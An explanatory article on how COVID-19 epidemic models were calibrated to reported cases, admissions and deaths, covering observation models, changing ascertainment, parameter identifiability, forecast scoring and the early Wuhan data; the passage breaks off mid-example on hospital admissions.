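# Calibrating COVID-19 models to reported data, and what it did to forecasts of hospital supplies

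## How epidemic models are fitted to reported cases, admissions and deaths

An epidemic model is a set of equations describing how an infection passes through a population. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and hospitals used such models to estimate how many people had already been infected, how many patients would need a bed or a ventilator in the coming weeks, and how many gowns and masks staff would use. The equations contain parameters, such as the rate at which an infectious person passes on the virus, and for a new disease nobody knows all their values. Modellers take some values from clinical studies and find the rest by calibration, which means choosing values that make the model's output match past data. *Calibration of transmission-dynamic infectious disease models* (Dankwa, Cavalli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 419 models of tuberculosis, HIV and malaria and found that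 in 92% of them the modellers had calibrated only some of the parameters.

COVID-19 models were fitted mostly to daily counts of positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths. All of these counts miss people, arrive late and change after publication. Errors in the counts cause errors in the model's parameters, which exponential growth magnifies in the forecast. If the estimated growth rate is too high by 0.05 a day, the forecast for two weeks ahead is about double what it should be.

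### Compartments, R and the growth rate

The simplest design in wide use is the SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It is a compartmental model, meaning that it sorts the population into groups and moves people between them. Of N people, S are susceptible, I are infectious and Z are removed, because they have recovered or died. (Textbooks write R for the removed group, which invites confusion with the reproduction number.) The daily changes are:

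dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dZ/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. The fraction S/N reduces that number as fewer people remain susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the daily rate at which people stop being infectious, so the mean infectious period is 1/γ days.

The SEIR model adds a group E of exposed people, who carry the virus but cannot yet pass it on. New infections enter E and move to I at rate κ:

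dE/dt = βSI/N − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

The reproduction number R is the average number of people one infected person infects. In both models, its starting value when everyone is susceptible is R0 = β/γ. As S shrinks, R falls to R0 × S/N. R also falls if people meet less, because that lowers β. Infections rise while R is above 1 and fall while it is below 1.

The growth rate r, defined by I(t) = I(0) × exp(rt), measures how fast infections grow, which R does not. The doubling time is 0.693/r. At the start of an SIR epidemic, r = β − γ. If β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 per day, R0 is 2, r is 0.10 per day and infections double about every seven days.

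The growth rate, r, can be read off a plot of counts on a logarithmic scale, but estimating R also requires an assumption about the generation time, the interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If every generation takes exactly T days, R = exp(rT). Other assumptions can give very different values. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average before restrictions, and showed that a growth rate of 0.25 a day was compatible with any R0 from 2 to 5, depending largely on how much transmission happens before symptoms. According to Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, assuming too long a generation time makes the estimate of R too high when R is above 1 and too low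 when it is below 1.

Many real-time estimates in 2020 used the renewal equation, I(t) = R(t) × Σ w(s) I(t − s), instead of a compartmental model. I(t) is the number of *new* infections on day t, and w(s) is the probability that s days pass between a person's infection and the infection of someone they infect. New infections today equal R times the sum of previous days' infections, weighted by how infectious those people are now.

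### One infection and three counts

These equations do not include reported cases, which lag behind infections, as do admissions and deaths. Suppose someone in England caught the virus on 1 April 2020. *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number* (Sherratt, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) used a mean incubation period of 5.2 days, so symptoms would begin around 6 April. A positive test would follow about four or five days later (the mean is 4.4 days in the paper's methods and 5.4 in its discussion). In the British records that Pellis and colleagues analysed, patients were admitted to hospital on average 5.1 days after their first symptoms, so admission would fall around 11 April. The mean time from symptoms to death was 14.3 days, so a death would fall around 20 April.

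Not every infected person appears in the counts of reported cases, admissions or deaths. Many never feel ill enough to seek a test, and others seek one but do not qualify. From 13 March 2020 the UK told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care. Mass community testing in England began only on 3 May. Someone who spent a week at home with a fever in April was therefore not counted as a case, an admission or a death.

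Laboratory testing misses some infected people through false negatives and delays the reporting of others. In the United States, the first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, performed badly. According to Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, the CDC then had to run all the early tests itself, which caused backlogs. The timing of reported cases also depends on which date a series uses. England's public case series used the date of the swab. A series that uses the date of publication adds the reporting delay to every entry and usually dips at weekends.

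Counts of hospital admissions and deaths depend on how they are defined. England dated an admission by the day of arrival if the patient had already tested positive, and otherwise by the day before diagnosis. In New Zealand, officials had to decide whether each infected patient was in hospital because of COVID-19 or for another reason, which took time. Plank, Watson and Maclaren (2024), in *Near-term forecasting of Covid-19 cases and hospitalisations in Aotearoa New Zealand*, found that the admissions data were typically incomplete for the latest one to two weeks. The English death series that Sherratt and colleagues used covered deaths within 28 days of a positive test, so it left out anyone who died untested.

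Researchers and public health officials at a 2024 workshop grouped these problems into five types, listed in *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues, 2026): incomplete reporting, late reporting, erratic day-to-day counts, totals over periods that do not suit the generation time, and dates of symptoms or reports used in place of dates of infection. Late reporting is especially harmful to forecasts because it affects the newest data. It makes counts for the last few days look low, an effect known as right truncation, and *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* warns that naive estimates will then understate growth. Forecasters can drop those days or use nowcasting to estimate what the counts will be once the late reports are in.

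### The observation model

A modeller who wants to compare infections with reports has to write this whole path down as mathematics. The result is the observation model. In the form that *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* uses, the expected number of reports on day t is

D(t) = Σ a(t − d) × I(t − d) × p(d),

summed over all delays d. I(t − d) is the number of people infected d days earlier, a(t − d) is the ascertainment rate, the share of those infections that will ever appear in the count, and p(d) is the probability that a report takes d days to arrive. Suppose 1,000 people catch the virus on a Monday, the ascertainment rate is 0.2, and a tenth of reports arrive on the eighth day. That Monday then contributes 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 reports to the Tuesday of the following week. The other 800 infections contribute nothing, ever.

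Reported counts scatter around D(t). Sherratt and colleagues, like Plank and colleagues, multiplied D(t) by a factor for the day of the week and then assumed a negative binomial distribution, which allows more scatter than the pure chance variation of a Poisson distribution. Its variance is μ + μ²/k, where μ is the mean and k is the size parameter. For a mean of 60 reports and k = 4, the standard deviation is 31, compared with about 8 for a Poisson distribution. Plank and colleagues chose k = 100, which is close to Poisson, and calculated the weekday factors directly from 15 weeks of data by comparing each day's count with the seven-day average around it.

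The fitting procedure treats a batch of late reports as a real surge if k is too large, and a real surge as noise if k is too small.

The delay distribution is usually the weakest part. Sherratt and colleagues held theirs fixed from March to August 2020 because they had too little data to let it vary by region or month, though they thought the wait for a test had probably shortened over the summer. Their model also has no ascertainment rate. They didn't need one because they were estimating R rather than the number of infections, and a constant ascertainment rate does not affect the estimate of R.

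### Least squares, likelihood and priors

Once the observation model is specified, calibration means finding the parameter values that best fit the observed counts. Methods differ in how they measure fit.

Least squares fitting uses the parameters that give the smallest sum of squared differences between the observed and modelled daily counts. It was the most common method in the review by Dankwa and colleagues, used for 20% of models. Its drawback for epidemics is that an error of 100 cases counts the same on a day with 200 cases as on a day with 5,000, so the days around the peak dominate the fit.

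Two data series on different scales also need weights. Smirnova and Baroonian (2024), in *Reconstruction of incidence reporting rate for SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant*, fitted one model to American cases and deaths together, weighting each so that the larger numbers would not dominate the fit. They concluded that between 12% and 37% of infections in the 2021 Delta wave were reported as cases. This estimate depends mainly on deaths, which determine the number of infections in the model once the fatality rates are set. Smirnova and Baroonian took those rates from earlier research, and the rates imply that about 0.27% of infected unvaccinated people die. If the true rates were all twice as high, the same deaths would imply half as many infections and a reporting rate roughly twice as large.

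Maximum likelihood replaces the squared difference with a probability. For given parameters, the observation model assigns a probability to each day's reported count. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities, and the best parameters are those that maximize it. A miss of 100 therefore counts much less on a day when the model predicts wide scatter than on a day when it predicts little.

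Bayesian methods multiply the likelihood by a prior, a distribution of the parameter values considered plausible before looking at the counts. Sherratt and colleagues, for example, centred their prior for the mean generation time on 3.6 days, with a standard deviation of 0.7 days. The product of the likelihood and the prior, suitably scaled, is the posterior distribution. Most teams cannot calculate the posterior directly, so they draw sets of parameter values from it by computer, often with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which 16% of the models in the review used. Running the model with many of these sets gives a range of forecasts.

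Plank and colleagues used a particle filter. They started 100,000 simulated epidemics, each with its own randomly drifting R. After each simulated day, they weighted every simulation by the probability it assigned to that day's reported case count. They then drew a new set of 100,000 in proportion to the weights, so simulations that fitted poorly tended to be dropped and those that fitted well tended to be copied. When the data ended, they ran the remaining simulations forward and used the spread of the results as the forecast.

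Priors are useful, but they can mislead when many values of a parameter fit the counts equally well (a problem of identifiability). The posterior is then essentially the same as the prior, and a narrow prior looks like a precise finding. The structure of the model can have the same effect. Spannaus, Papamarkou and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the spread of COVID-19*, fitted Tennessee's case counts twice, once with a constant reporting rate and once with a rate that could change from week to week. Cases dipped in April 2020. The constant-rate model could reproduce the dip only through a fall in transmission, while in the flexible model much of it came from a fall in reporting. Both models reproduced the dip, and the case counts were not enough to determine which explanation was right.

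Readers of a published forecast often cannot check any of these choices. Dankwa and colleagues reviewed models of long-studied diseases, mostly built without the time pressure of March 2020. They found no clear statement of the measure of fit for 45% of the models, and accessible code for only 20%. In 5%, the modellers had tuned the parameters by hand.

### When the share of infections detected changes

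How much does under-reporting matter? Less than one might expect, as long as it stays the same. Suppose infections grow as I(0) × exp(rt) and a constant share a of them enters the count. Reports are then a × I(0) × exp(rt), and on a logarithmic scale

log(reports) = log(a) + log I(0) + rt.

On a log plot of reported cases over time, a constant ascertainment rate moves the line up or down and a fixed delay distribution shifts it, but neither changes its slope. The growth rate, and any R calculated from it, is therefore correct whether one in two infections is reported or one in fifty. Gostic and colleagues caution that the usual methods assume every infection was observed, so their uncertainty intervals are too narrow even when the central estimate is sound.

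The same algebra means that a constant ascertainment rate cannot be estimated from growing case counts. *Evaluating undercounts in epidemics* examines a method proposed for estimating it and shows that, during exponential growth, the method's estimate depends only on the growth rate.

The share of infections that were reported, or the ascertainment rate, changed in the spring of 2020 because countries were building up testing from almost nothing. If infections grow at 0.10 a day while the ascertainment rate doubles over 14 days, the doubling adds 0.693/14 ≈ 0.05 a day to the growth rate of reported cases, which becomes about 0.15 a day. With a generation time of five days, the simple formula R = exp(rT) gives exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 for infections and exp(0.75) ≈ 2.1 for reported cases. If testing instead falls behind and the ascertainment rate halves over 14 days, the estimate of R from reported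 cases is too low.

| | Ascertainment constant | Doubles in 14 days | Halves in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of infections per day | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Growth of reported cases per day | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Apparent doubling time | 6.9 days | 4.6 days | 13.7 days |
| Apparent R | 1.65 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

A hospital with 100 admissions a day should expect about 406 a day in two weeks at the true growth rate, but it would prepare for 811 if it used the growth rate of reported cases. When testing stops expanding, case growth drops from 0.15 to 0.10 and the apparent R from 2.1 to 1.65, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. If a government has just closed the schools, the drop will look like an effect of the closure.

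A different formula gives lower estimates of R0 but does not remove the bias. Pitzer and colleagues calculated R0 as 1 + rV + f(1 − f)(rV)², where V is the mean generation time and f is the share of it that passes before a person becomes infectious. With V at five days and f at one half, the bias still raises the estimate from 1.56 to 1.89.

They also simulated the problem, using an SEIR epidemic in a population of one million in which a tenth of cases were initially tested. When the detected share rose steadily, the estimate of R0 was too high. An abrupt change in testing criteria temporarily threw the estimate of R off by up to a factor of two. The percentage of tests that are positive gives some warning, but an ambiguous one. It also shifts when laboratories add capacity without detecting a larger share of infections, and the estimate of R stays sound in that case. A change in the reporting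 delay was the hardest problem to spot, because it biased the estimates but barely changed the percentage positive.

### Cases, admissions or deaths

Because testing distorts case counts so badly, many teams fitted their models to admissions or deaths instead, though those data have other faults. The figures below are for England in the spring and summer of 2020. Chance scatter is the Poisson minimum on the peak day, calculated as 1 divided by the square root of the count.

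| | Positive tests | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lag after infection | about 10 days | about 10 days | about 20 days |
| Whom the count misses | people with mild or no symptoms, or without access to a test | everyone who stays out of hospital, including severe cases when beds run short | survivors, and people who died untested |
| What shifts the count without any change in transmission | test supply and criteria | admission thresholds, age of those infected | definition of a COVID-19 death, outbreaks in care homes |
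| Peak daily count | 4,798 | 3,099 | 975 |
| Chance scatter at the peak | 1.4% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

Real scatter is larger than the figure in the last row, and it increases quickly in smaller places. A region with 20 deaths a day has chance scatter of 22%. Deaths also blur the timing of events because the interval from symptoms to death varies widely between people, with a standard deviation of 9.5 days, compared with 5.6 days for the interval to a test. Gostic and colleagues showed with synthetic data that shifting a death curve back by the average delay does not recover the infection curve.

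Sherratt and colleagues ran the same model on English cases, admissions and deaths, and got different estimates of R. In the North East and Yorkshire, the estimate from admissions fell below 1 on 1 April 2020, and the estimate from positive tests did so on 22 April. Between late May and early August, the national estimate from cases averaged 14% above the one from deaths. The series partly covered different groups of people. Those under 50 made up 24% of positive tests in late March and 77% by late August, as testing spread from hospitals to the community, while people under 45 never exceeded 12.8% of admissions. Part of the gap between the estimates may therefore have been real, with the virus spreading faster among the young.

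The evidence is mixed. *Estimates of regional infectivity of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom* compared several British sources and found that they gave similar values of R after the first peak, with no systematic bias in those from cases. Admissions are also not always more reliable than cases. *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza* reports that, in an earlier influenza pandemic, admissions led to underestimates of R in both waves because hospitals were overloaded, and the study relied on deaths instead. Sherratt and colleagues concluded that no source was clearly superior and advised publishing the estimates side by side without pooling them. That seems right for R, because the disagreement between estimates is informative.

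For forecasting beds or ventilators, admissions have an obvious advantage because they are nearly the quantity the planner wants. A model fitted to deaths must work back to infections through an assumed infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, and then forward to admissions through an infection hospitalisation ratio, and each ratio adds error. The New Zealand team avoided this by forecasting reported cases, without estimating infections, and multiplying by the recent share of reported cases who went to hospital. If testing declines, reported cases fall and that share rises, and the two changes roughly cancel in the forecast of admissions. Because hospital data were incomplete, the team had to estimate the share from cases at least three weeks old, so the method works only while the share changes slowly.

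### Good fits and good forecasts

A close match between a calibrated model and past data is weak evidence that the model's parameters are right. In *Resolving parameter uncertainty in SIR models through population-level serological surveillance*, Pant, Levine and colleagues (2026) simulated an epidemic with a transmission rate (β) of 0.2 and a recovery rate (γ) of 0.1, and so an R0 of 2. They kept only one in 50 infectious people in the data and fitted an SIR model as though there were no others. The fitted curve missed the data by less than 2%, but the recovery rate was wrong by about 1,000%, the transmission rate by about 500% and R0 by about 50%.

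In the thinned data, the epidemic appears to peak and fade after infecting a tiny part of the population. An SIR model with a fixed population can reproduce that only if R0 is barely above 1, and it can then match the observed speed only if people infect others and recover within about a day. A constant ascertainment rate doesn't affect the early growth rate, but it badly distorts the estimates of R0 and the infectious period when the model is fitted to the peak and decline.

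Validation means testing the model on data not used to calibrate it. Published counts change as late reports arrive, so a fair test of a forecast uses the data vintage, meaning the dataset as it stood on the day of the forecast. Plank and colleagues did this for weekly dates from October 2022 to July 2023. For each date, they fitted the model only to the data supplied by then, gaps included, and compared its forecasts for the next three weeks with what the health ministry later recorded. The forecasts performed reasonably well, though performance generally worsened at longer horizons.

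Most such forecasts come with prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that did contain it. If a forecaster issues 90% intervals for 50 American states and 30 of the outcomes fall inside, coverage is 60% and the forecaster was overconfident. A forecast can have high coverage and still be poor if its intervals are too wide to be useful or its errors are all in the same direction. In the New Zealand forecast of 16 April 2023, nearly all the later daily counts of cases and admissions fell inside the 90% interval, but most of them were below the predicted median.

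The weighted interval score deals with width and accuracy together. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams for the United States and supplied the CDC's public forecasting page. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which y falls outside, if it does. A miss costs more when the forecaster claimed more certainty: each unit outside a 90% interval adds 20 points, each unit outside a 50% interval only 4. For K intervals and a median m, the weighted interval score is

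WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½),

and lower is better.

Say a team forecasts 100 admissions, with a 50% interval of 90 to 110 and a 90% interval of 70 to 130, and 150 patients arrive. The median is off by 50, which contributes 25. The 50% interval scores 20 + 4 × 40 = 180, and a quarter of that is 45. The 90% interval scores 60 + 20 × 20 = 460, and a twentieth of that is 23. The sum is 93, and dividing by 2.5 gives 37.2. A more cautious team with the same median and intervals twice as wide (80 to 120 and 40 to 160) does better on that day and worse on an ordinary one:

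| Outcome | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 105 admissions | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| 150 admissions | 37.2 | 28.4 |

The Hub's version of the score uses 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026) describes the score as the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses the same 11 levels. The score is in the units of the data, so big states and big waves dominate a plain average. Plank and colleagues avoided this by applying a closely related measure to the logarithm of the counts, so that the result reflects relative error.

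The weighted interval score gives a forecast credit for being close to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of bed demand, one centred on 60 and the other, with less spread, on 80, when the outcome is 190. The older logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, rates the first slightly better because its tail is fatter. The weighted interval score rates the second better, at 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better). A hospital preparing for the 95th percentile would have set up 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first, so the second would have been more useful, though either would have left the hospital more than 60 beds short.

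The score also penalizes misses in either direction equally. If 50 patients had arrived in the example above, the narrow forecast would again have scored 37.2. But a hospital that planned for 100 ventilated patients has idle machines if it receives 50, and 50 people without a ventilator if it receives 150.

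## Wuhan, early 2020: fitting a model to the first case counts

Doctors in Wuhan began to see unexplained cases of pneumonia in December 2019. By the end of that month there were just over 40 cases, according to *Epidemiology of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*. *Prediction of the COVID-19 epidemic trends based on SEIR and AI models* reports that China had 80,653 confirmed cases by 6 March 2020, 49,871 of them in Wuhan. For several weeks these counts were almost the only data on how fast the new disease spread, and many teams fitted models to them. One American forecast of hospital demand later used the shape of Wuhan's death curve as a template.

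Early forecasts varied widely. *Determining an effective short term COVID-19 prediction model in ASEAN countries* describes estimates of R0 from 2 to 6, predicted peaks from mid-February to late March, and predicted totals from 50,000 infections to millions. *A simple transmission dynamics model for predicting the evolution of COVID-19* reports one SEIR model that predicted 11,044 cases in Wuhan by the end of February if R0 was 1.9, 70,258 if it was 2.6 and 227,989 if it was 3.1.

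Some of this disagreement came from the case counts, because the definition of a case kept changing. But even a perfect record of the first weeks would not have resolved it, because very different epidemics can start with the same case curve.

### Seven case definitions in seven weeks

Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, collected the seven versions of the case definition that China's National Health Commission issued between 15 January and 3 March 2020.

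| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 January | Required a link to Wuhan or a wet market there, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia (one was that antibiotics had failed) and a full genome sequence |
| 2 | 18 January | Dropped the antibiotic criterion and accepted a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, in place of sequencing |
| 3 | 22 January | Nothing that affects the count |
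| 4 | 27 January | Accepted links to other affected areas, and two clinical signs out of three |
| 5 | 4 February | In Hubei only, accepted a clinical diagnosis with signs of pneumonia on a chest image and no positive test |
| 6 | 18 February | Withdrew the clinical category |
| 7 | 3 March | Accepted an antibody test as confirmation |

Hubei began applying version 5 on 12 February, and the daily count briefly surged, as *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* notes. Officials presented the change as a way to clear a backlog of tests. According to *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China*, most earlier modelling papers on China ended their data before 13 February to avoid the jump.

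That cut-off leaves the earlier changes in the data, and Tsang and colleagues concluded that one of them had a larger effect. They assumed that cases grew exponentially until the lockdown of 23 January and at a different rate afterwards, and that each new definition multiplied the share of infections detected. They let each change affect cases with onset up to ten days before it, because doctors could reclassify patients who had already fallen ill. The detected share rose 7.1-fold from version 1 to version 2 (95% credible interval 4.8 to 10.9), 2.8-fold from version 2 to version 4, and 4.2-fold from version 4 to version 5. They estimated that if version 5 had applied from the start, with enough tests, China would have confirmed 232,000 cases by 20 February (161,000 to 359,000) instead of 55,508.

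The adjustment roughly halves the growth rate before the lockdown:

| | Wuhan | Rest of Hubei | Rest of mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per day, unadjusted | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Growth per day, adjusted | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Doubling time, unadjusted | 4.5 days | 3.9 days | 3.6 days |
| Doubling time, adjusted | 8.7 days | 7.0 days | 7.0 days |

Projecting Wuhan's epidemic two weeks ahead at the unadjusted growth rate would have given 2.7 times as many cases as using the adjusted rate. The adjustment also lowers R0. If the mean interval between successive cases is 7.5 days, R0 falls from between 2.8 and 3.5 to between 1.8 and 2.0. With another team's estimate of 4.7 days, it falls from about 2 to about 1.5.

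*Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* treats every change to the case definition except version 5 as minor, because the case counts did not jump when the others came out. This is weak evidence against the 7.1, because a change that spreads over ten days of onset dates during exponential growth steepens the curve without leaving a visible step. But the lack of a step also makes the 7.1 uncertain, since Tsang and colleagues had little to distinguish the effect of a wider definition from that of anything else that steepened the curve in those days, such as more test kits or more alert doctors. In addition, their data covered laboratory-confirmed cases, which should not include patients diagnosed from a chest image alone, so wider testing probably explains part of the 4.2-fold rise in February.

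*Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* used a separate model and also found the earlier rise in detection. It estimated that the reported share of cases rose from 3.5% before 19 January to 36.6% afterwards, and that R0 was 2.33. The exact size of the increase remains doubtful, but a large rise in detection around 18 January seems likely. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating effects of intervention measures on COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan*, warned that changes in detection also bias estimates of the lockdown's effect.

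Faster diagnosis also distorted the counts. The median time from first symptoms to diagnosis in Wuhan fell from 20 days in the first phase of the epidemic to 3 days in the last, according to *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 outbreaks in Wuhan, China*. When delays shrink, older and newer cases are reported at the same time, so a curve of cases by report date rises too steeply. Tsang and colleagues avoided this by using dates of symptom onset.

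### What early growth can determine

Even with perfect counts, a modeller would have faced a problem of identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if complete, noise-free data would determine its value, and practically identifiable if the short, noisy series available is enough to determine it.

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the SEIR equations for exposed and infectious people simplify to

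dE/dt = βI − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

After a few days both groups grow at the same rate r. Writing E = E(0) × exp(rt) and I = I(0) × exp(rt) and substituting gives

(r + κ) × E(0) = β × I(0)

(r + γ) × I(0) = κ × E(0)

Multiplying the two lines and cancelling E(0) × I(0) leaves

(r + κ)(r + γ) = βκ.

The case counts supply r. The other three quantities are unknown, and there is one equation. Dividing both sides by κγ shows what this means for R0, which is β/γ:

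R0 = (1 + r/κ)(1 + r/γ).

Each row of the following table describes an epidemic that grows by 0.10 a day.

| Latent period (1/κ) | Infectious period (1/γ) | β per day | R0 | Eventually infected without controls | Cut in transmission that stops growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 3 days | 0.52 | 1.56 | 62% | 36% |
| 5 days | 5 days | 0.45 | 2.25 | 85% | 56% |
| 5 days | 10 days | 0.30 | 3.0 | 94% | 67% |

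The longer people take to pass the virus on, the more people each of them must infect to produce the same daily growth. Early case counts look identical in all three epidemics. Forecasts for the next week or two are also the same because they depend only on r, so a hospital planning only that far ahead can ignore the differences. The epidemics differ in when they peak, how many people they infect and how strict the controls must be.

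Sauer, Berry and colleagues, in *Identifiability of infection model parameters early in an epidemic*, tested this on a simulated SEIR epidemic in a population of a million. They tried to recover β, κ and γ from the case data, starting from 1,000 different guesses that were off by about 50%. With data from days 50 to 100, which included the peak, more than 95% of the attempts came within 0.1% of the true values. The estimates scattered when they used data from days 0 to 50, and a different method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, did no better. They concluded that before the peak, a modeller must know two of the three parameters from other sources to estimate the third.

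### Two attempts on the Wuhan data

Roda and colleagues, in *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?*, blamed poor identifiability for the wide spread of forecasts. They used Bayesian methods to fit an SIR and an SEIR model to Wuhan's confirmed cases. Many combinations of the transmission rate and the ratio of confirmed cases to infections matched the counts equally well (summarized in *From apparent to true*), and a team's forecast depended on which combination it chose. The SIR model also scored much better than the SEIR model on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. Adding a latent period made the model more realistic, but the counts held too little information to estimate that period. More generally, Melikechi (2021) notes that too many features can make a model's parameters harder to infer early in an epidemic.

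*From apparent to true* says that Roda and colleagues overcame the problem through their choice of sampling algorithm. I would not expect any algorithm to do that.

A good fitting method explores the full set of values that fit the data well and gives an interval that accurately reflects the uncertainty, but only more data or a prior can make that set smaller.

In *COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan demonstrates the limitations of publicly available case numbers*, Raimúndez, Dudkin and colleagues (2021) put themselves in the position of a modeller in early February 2020. Using as little outside knowledge as possible, they fitted an SEIR model with an extra compartment for deaths to three combinations of Wuhan's reported cases, recoveries and deaths from 9 January to 9 February.

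All three fits followed the data well but gave unrealistic parameters. The 99% credible intervals for κ ran from 0.0039 to 0.0428 a day, which implies an incubation period of 23 to 258 days. The World Health Organization estimated 5 to 6 days. A second method, which fixes one parameter at a time and refits all the others, gave much wider intervals that did include realistic values, revealing uncertainty that the credible intervals did not show.

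Changes in the case definition may partly explain this. Raimúndez and colleagues used counts only up to 9 February because the criteria changed afterwards, and their model assumed that the counts included every infectious person. But if Tsang and colleagues are right, the share of infections detected had already risen about 20-fold (7.1 × 2.8) by the time version 4 of the definition took effect. A model with no ascertainment rate can fit that rise only as growth in infections.

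Outside information improved some of the estimates. A weak prior on the incubation period, taken from a study of travellers from Wuhan, was enough to make that estimate plausible, but the death and recovery rates needed strong priors. The team then added people without symptoms to the model in three ways. Every version fitted reasonably well, although one required an implausibly large number of people to be immune at the start. The team could not tell from the counts whether infection without symptoms mattered, although other evidence already made clear that it did.

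### Does the peak settle it?

Sauer and colleagues recovered their parameters once the data included the peak, but they knew the population size and had simulated the data from the same model they fitted. Relaxing either condition makes the parameters ambiguous again.

Chen, Rapti and colleagues (2024) showed in *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* that when the initial number of susceptible people is unknown, even a complete, noise-free record of infectious people fits two solutions, with the latent and infectious periods swapped. For example, a latent period of five days and an infectious period of two days produce the same curve as a latent period of two days and an infectious period of five, if only 40% as many people were susceptible at the start in the second case. A modeller who knows that nobody was immune can reject the second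 solution.

Under-reporting makes the parameters even harder to estimate. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2025), in *Identifiability in epidemic models with prior immunity and under-reporting*, proved that reported cases alone cannot determine the transmission rate β, the reported share p and the share π of people immune at the start, even with perfect data from the whole epidemic and a known recovery rate. Early growth depends on β(1 − π), because contacts with immune people cause no infections. The speed at which susceptible people run out, for a given number of reported cases, depends on β/p, because each reported case represents 1/p infections. Two epidemics with the same β(1 − π), the same β/p and the same initial number of reported cases therefore produce identical curves of reported cases throughout.

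Suppose an epidemic has a recovery rate of 1, a transmission rate β of 1.9, a reported fraction p of 0.4 and an initially immune fraction π of 0.3. A modeller who wrongly assumes no prior immunity can match the curve of reported cases exactly with β = 1.33 and p = 0.28. (The paper gives 1.14 and 0.24, which preserve β/p but not β(1 − π).) In a population of 10,000, both models produce about 1,260 reported cases, but the mistaken one puts total infections at about 4,500 instead of 3,200 and R0 at 1.33 instead of 1.9.

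The same proof shows that knowing any one of the three parameters fixes the other two. Immunity to a new virus was presumably close to zero in Wuhan, so in principle modelers could have estimated the ascertainment rate from the case curve. But that works only when an epidemic slows because susceptible people run out, and Wuhan's slowed because of the lockdown. Tsang and colleagues estimated that growth there went from 0.08 to −0.15 a day after 23 January, when even their adjusted total of 127,000 cases was only about 1% of the city's population. Modelers can learn a good deal about the controls from such a peak, but almost nothing about how many infections the counts missed.

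Real data that include a natural-looking peak can also mislead. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, fitted New York City's Omicron cases from November 2021 to February 2022, with the share of infections reported as a free parameter. An infectious period of 2.9 days with an R0 of about 1.5 gave an error of 6.4%. The least plausible answer, an infectious period of 25.6 days with an R0 of about 5.5, fitted best, with an error of 5.9%. The two curves almost coincide, yet 59% of the population is infected in the first model and more than 99% in the second. Perfect data could distinguish the models because their curves separate slightly in the tail of the outbreak, but noise in the real counts hides that difference.

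Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, proposed a simple measure of practical identifiability. If a parameter's 95% confidence interval runs from L to U, their Practical Identifiability Index is

PII = log10(U/L).

A value of 1 means that the upper limit is ten times the lower one. They call a parameter tightly constrained below 0.1 and poorly constrained from 1 upwards. The adjusted growth rate for Wuhan, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.10, scores 0.22. The interval for κ that Raimúndez and colleagues obtained scores 1.04. (Both are credible intervals, and the second is a 99% one, so the comparison is rough.)

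In SEIR simulations with all three rates unknown, the index for κ and γ often stayed at 1 or more until the data covered the later part of the epidemic. Adding counts of people currently infectious and people recovered lowered the index considerably. The reported share seemed easier to estimate, but the simulated fits started with the true number of infectious people, which nobody knew in January 2020. A modeler who has that number can work out the reported share from the height of the case curve.

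A low index does not guarantee a correct estimate. Of the 104 simulated combinations that scored below 0.1, 27 had intervals that contained the true value less than 90% of the time. The index also depends on the assumed noise. When Karami and colleagues fitted a model with under-reporting to influenza cases from San Francisco in 1918, a negative binomial distribution generally gave wider intervals than a Poisson distribution. With all 63 days of data, the negative binomial interval for the recovery rate extended to zero, which makes the index infinite.

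### A five-fold difference in admissions

For a hospital planner, the ascertainment rate matters more than the length of the latent period. Consider a city of one million with an R0 of 2.5 and no controls. The share z of people who eventually catch the virus solves

1 − z = exp(−2.5z),

which gives z = 0.89, or about 890,000 people. Doctors have noticed that 20% of reported cases end up in hospital, and for simplicity all admissions come from reported cases.

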